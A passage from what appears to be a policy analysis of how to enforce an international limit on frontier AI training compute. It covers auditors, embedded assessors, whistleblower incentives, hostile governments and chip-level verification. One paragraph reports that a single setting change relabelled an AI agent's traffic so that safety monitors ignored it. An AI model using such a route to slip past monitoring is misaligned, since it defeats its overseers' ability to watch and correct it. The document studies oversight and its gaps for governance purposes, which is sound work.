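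However, the auditors report to a board that may want the run to continue. Gomez and colleagues cite doubts raised in earlier work about whether auditors could remain independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. If an auditor finds 40,000 mislabelled chips and the directors do nothing, she has no one else to report it to unless the statute provides someone.

Outside reviewers do not depend on the board for promotion, though the company still pays them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) argues for hiring a firm to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It acknowledges that a firm may be too generous to a large client it wants to keep. Large accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but know little about frontier AI, while specialist evaluators know frontier AI but little about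 compliance reviews, so the paper suggests combining them. A numerical limit largely avoids another problem the paper raises, which is that reviews can become box-ticking when commitments are vague.

The timing of the reviews is a more serious problem for a training limit. Even the most thorough option Homewood and colleagues propose has a review every 12 months, and the run in the example crosses the limit in 29 days. A reviewer could tell the authority in December that the ledger had been false since February, and by then the company might have been selling the model for months. Fear of that discovery might deter the accountant, but the reviewer could not stop the run.

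Assessors who work inside the company could notice much sooner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and keeping them there continuously, as American nuclear regulators do with inspectors at power plants. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic examining how the company monitors its AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitors ignored it. An assessor with access to the scheduler could similarly look for false labels in a computation ledger. The paper also mentions that assessors might one day check compliance with agreements on the pace of AI development.

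So far these arrangements depend on the company's consent. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could remove most non-public information from their report. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised employee-like access. But a company that admits assessors risks embarrassment and lawsuits that a competitor avoids by refusing. A treaty could remove this disadvantage by requiring every developer to admit assessors. Finding enough of them would be harder, since few organisations can do the work, and their staff may hope for a job at the company they are assessing. A cooling-off period before they can take such a job, like the year that applies to some American bank examiners, would help but would make recruitment even harder.

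The treaty officer could also send the ledger directly to the national authority each week, without asking the chief executive. The statute could give her the same duty as ZTE's court-appointed monitor, who had to report violations himself if the company did not. The authority would then have the figures before a dispute began. But colleagues might treat her as an informant and stop telling her things. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees withheld information from reviewers because they feared retaliation or wanted to protect their pay, though some also told reviewers about problems they had hidden from management. The scheduler could send the raw figures automatically, but a person would still have chosen the labels.

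For this reason other employees need protection if they report a false label. California's whistleblower section might not cover the finance analyst or the engineer who watches utilisation. How much such protection helps depends on how many people know. If 20 people know about a false ledger and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one will is 88 percent. If only three know, it is 27 percent. A careful manager who wanted to falsify the ledger would therefore involve few people and choose loyal ones.

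Parella recommends that treaty drafters include terms that let outsiders compare companies, indicators that companies can measure, and an explanation of how the rule fits a company's own purpose. For a training limit, each developer could report on a common form what share of its chips' work it has accounted for, how many notices it filed late, and how many hours it took to obey a halt order. An international body could publish the results every year. Parella argues that comparisons help the employees who champion a rule, because those employees compete for money with marketing and product development and need to show a return. A treaty officer would have a better case for hiring people if she could tell the board that a competitor halts training runs in two hours while her company takes nine.

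But the least honest companies might get the best scores. A developer that reports three late notices may keep better records than one that reports none. Assessors would need to check the indicators before anyone ranked companies by them.

The advice about purpose could also backfire. Parella herself calls purpose a "double-edged sword" and gives the example of Tesla, whose mission to speed up sustainable energy may crowd out concern for the human rights of the people who mine its battery metals. A company whose purpose is to build the most capable AI could easily see a training limit as an obstacle.

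### A government that wants the run

All of these measures rely on an authority that wants to hear about a breach. Suppose instead that the defence ministry secretly tells the company to train a model with 5×10²⁶ operations. A national security exemption in the statute makes the run lawful under domestic law, and a secrecy order forbids the treaty officer to discuss it. Her weekly ledger goes to officials who already know about the run. The state has broken its international obligation, but the treaty places no duty on her, and she would commit a crime by revealing the run.

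Staff can rarely uphold a rule against their own government, and the clearest evidence is the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975, but it employed tens of thousands of people to work on weapons the treaty banned. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. If each employee had had an independent one-in-ten chance of speaking out every year, somebody would have revealed the programme almost immediately. The convention had no inspectors for employees to tell, and the state could punish their families.

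A government that dislikes the limit might prefer to leave the treaty openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that states cannot physically stop each other's training runs, so a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. He recommends that a state give four months' notice before it withdraws, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. The notice period protects other states only if the company keeps obeying the limit throughout, since the 50,000 chips in the example could perform about 4×10²⁶ operations in four months. The treaty officer could matter here, provided the statute remained in force and officials had not told her to ignore it.

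Outside verification would have to supply what a hostile government withholds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that companies used their declared chips as they claimed and checking that nobody has hidden other chips. Devices attached to the network between chips could record the traffic, and power meters could show whether a cluster is busier than its owner claims. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run on computers they trust. Finding hidden data centres would depend mostly on intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers.

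Inspectors could also check chips at random. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers a system in which chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training, and inspectors examine a sample of the chips. If one chip in 50 holds a snapshot of a forbidden run, inspectors who check 100 chips at random have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. The paper proves that a developer cannot improve its odds of avoiding detection by using more chips for less time. Twice as many chips working for half as long would store the same number of snapshots, spread over more machines. The method works only if inspectors know about the chips and the owners cannot delete the snapshots. A state that designed the chips could arrange to delete them.

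Much of this technology does not exist yet. In a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade both the chips' built-in features and the attached devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people take part in the deception and how loyal they are. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely at first on employees, the people a determined government can most easily silence.

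Control over chip supplies might give other states some leverage. Belfield proposes that countries should be allowed to import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules. He notes that each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Such a rule could restrain a country that imports its chips, if the suppliers kept the restriction in place for longer than the 89 days the ban on ZTE lasted. It would do little to restrain the United States, where Nvidia designs the chips and several leading developers train their models. Finke mentions proposals for signatories to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could halt the others' training, but does not assume that any state would agree.

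Foreign inspectors would learn most from interviews if employees could answer without fear. In November 2002 the UN Security Council tried to make this possible in Iraq by authorising weapons inspectors to interview Iraqi scientists without government observers, and to take the scientists and their families out of the country for the interviews. The inspectors struggled to get private interviews even inside Iraq, and they withdrew in March 2003, apparently without having taken anyone abroad.
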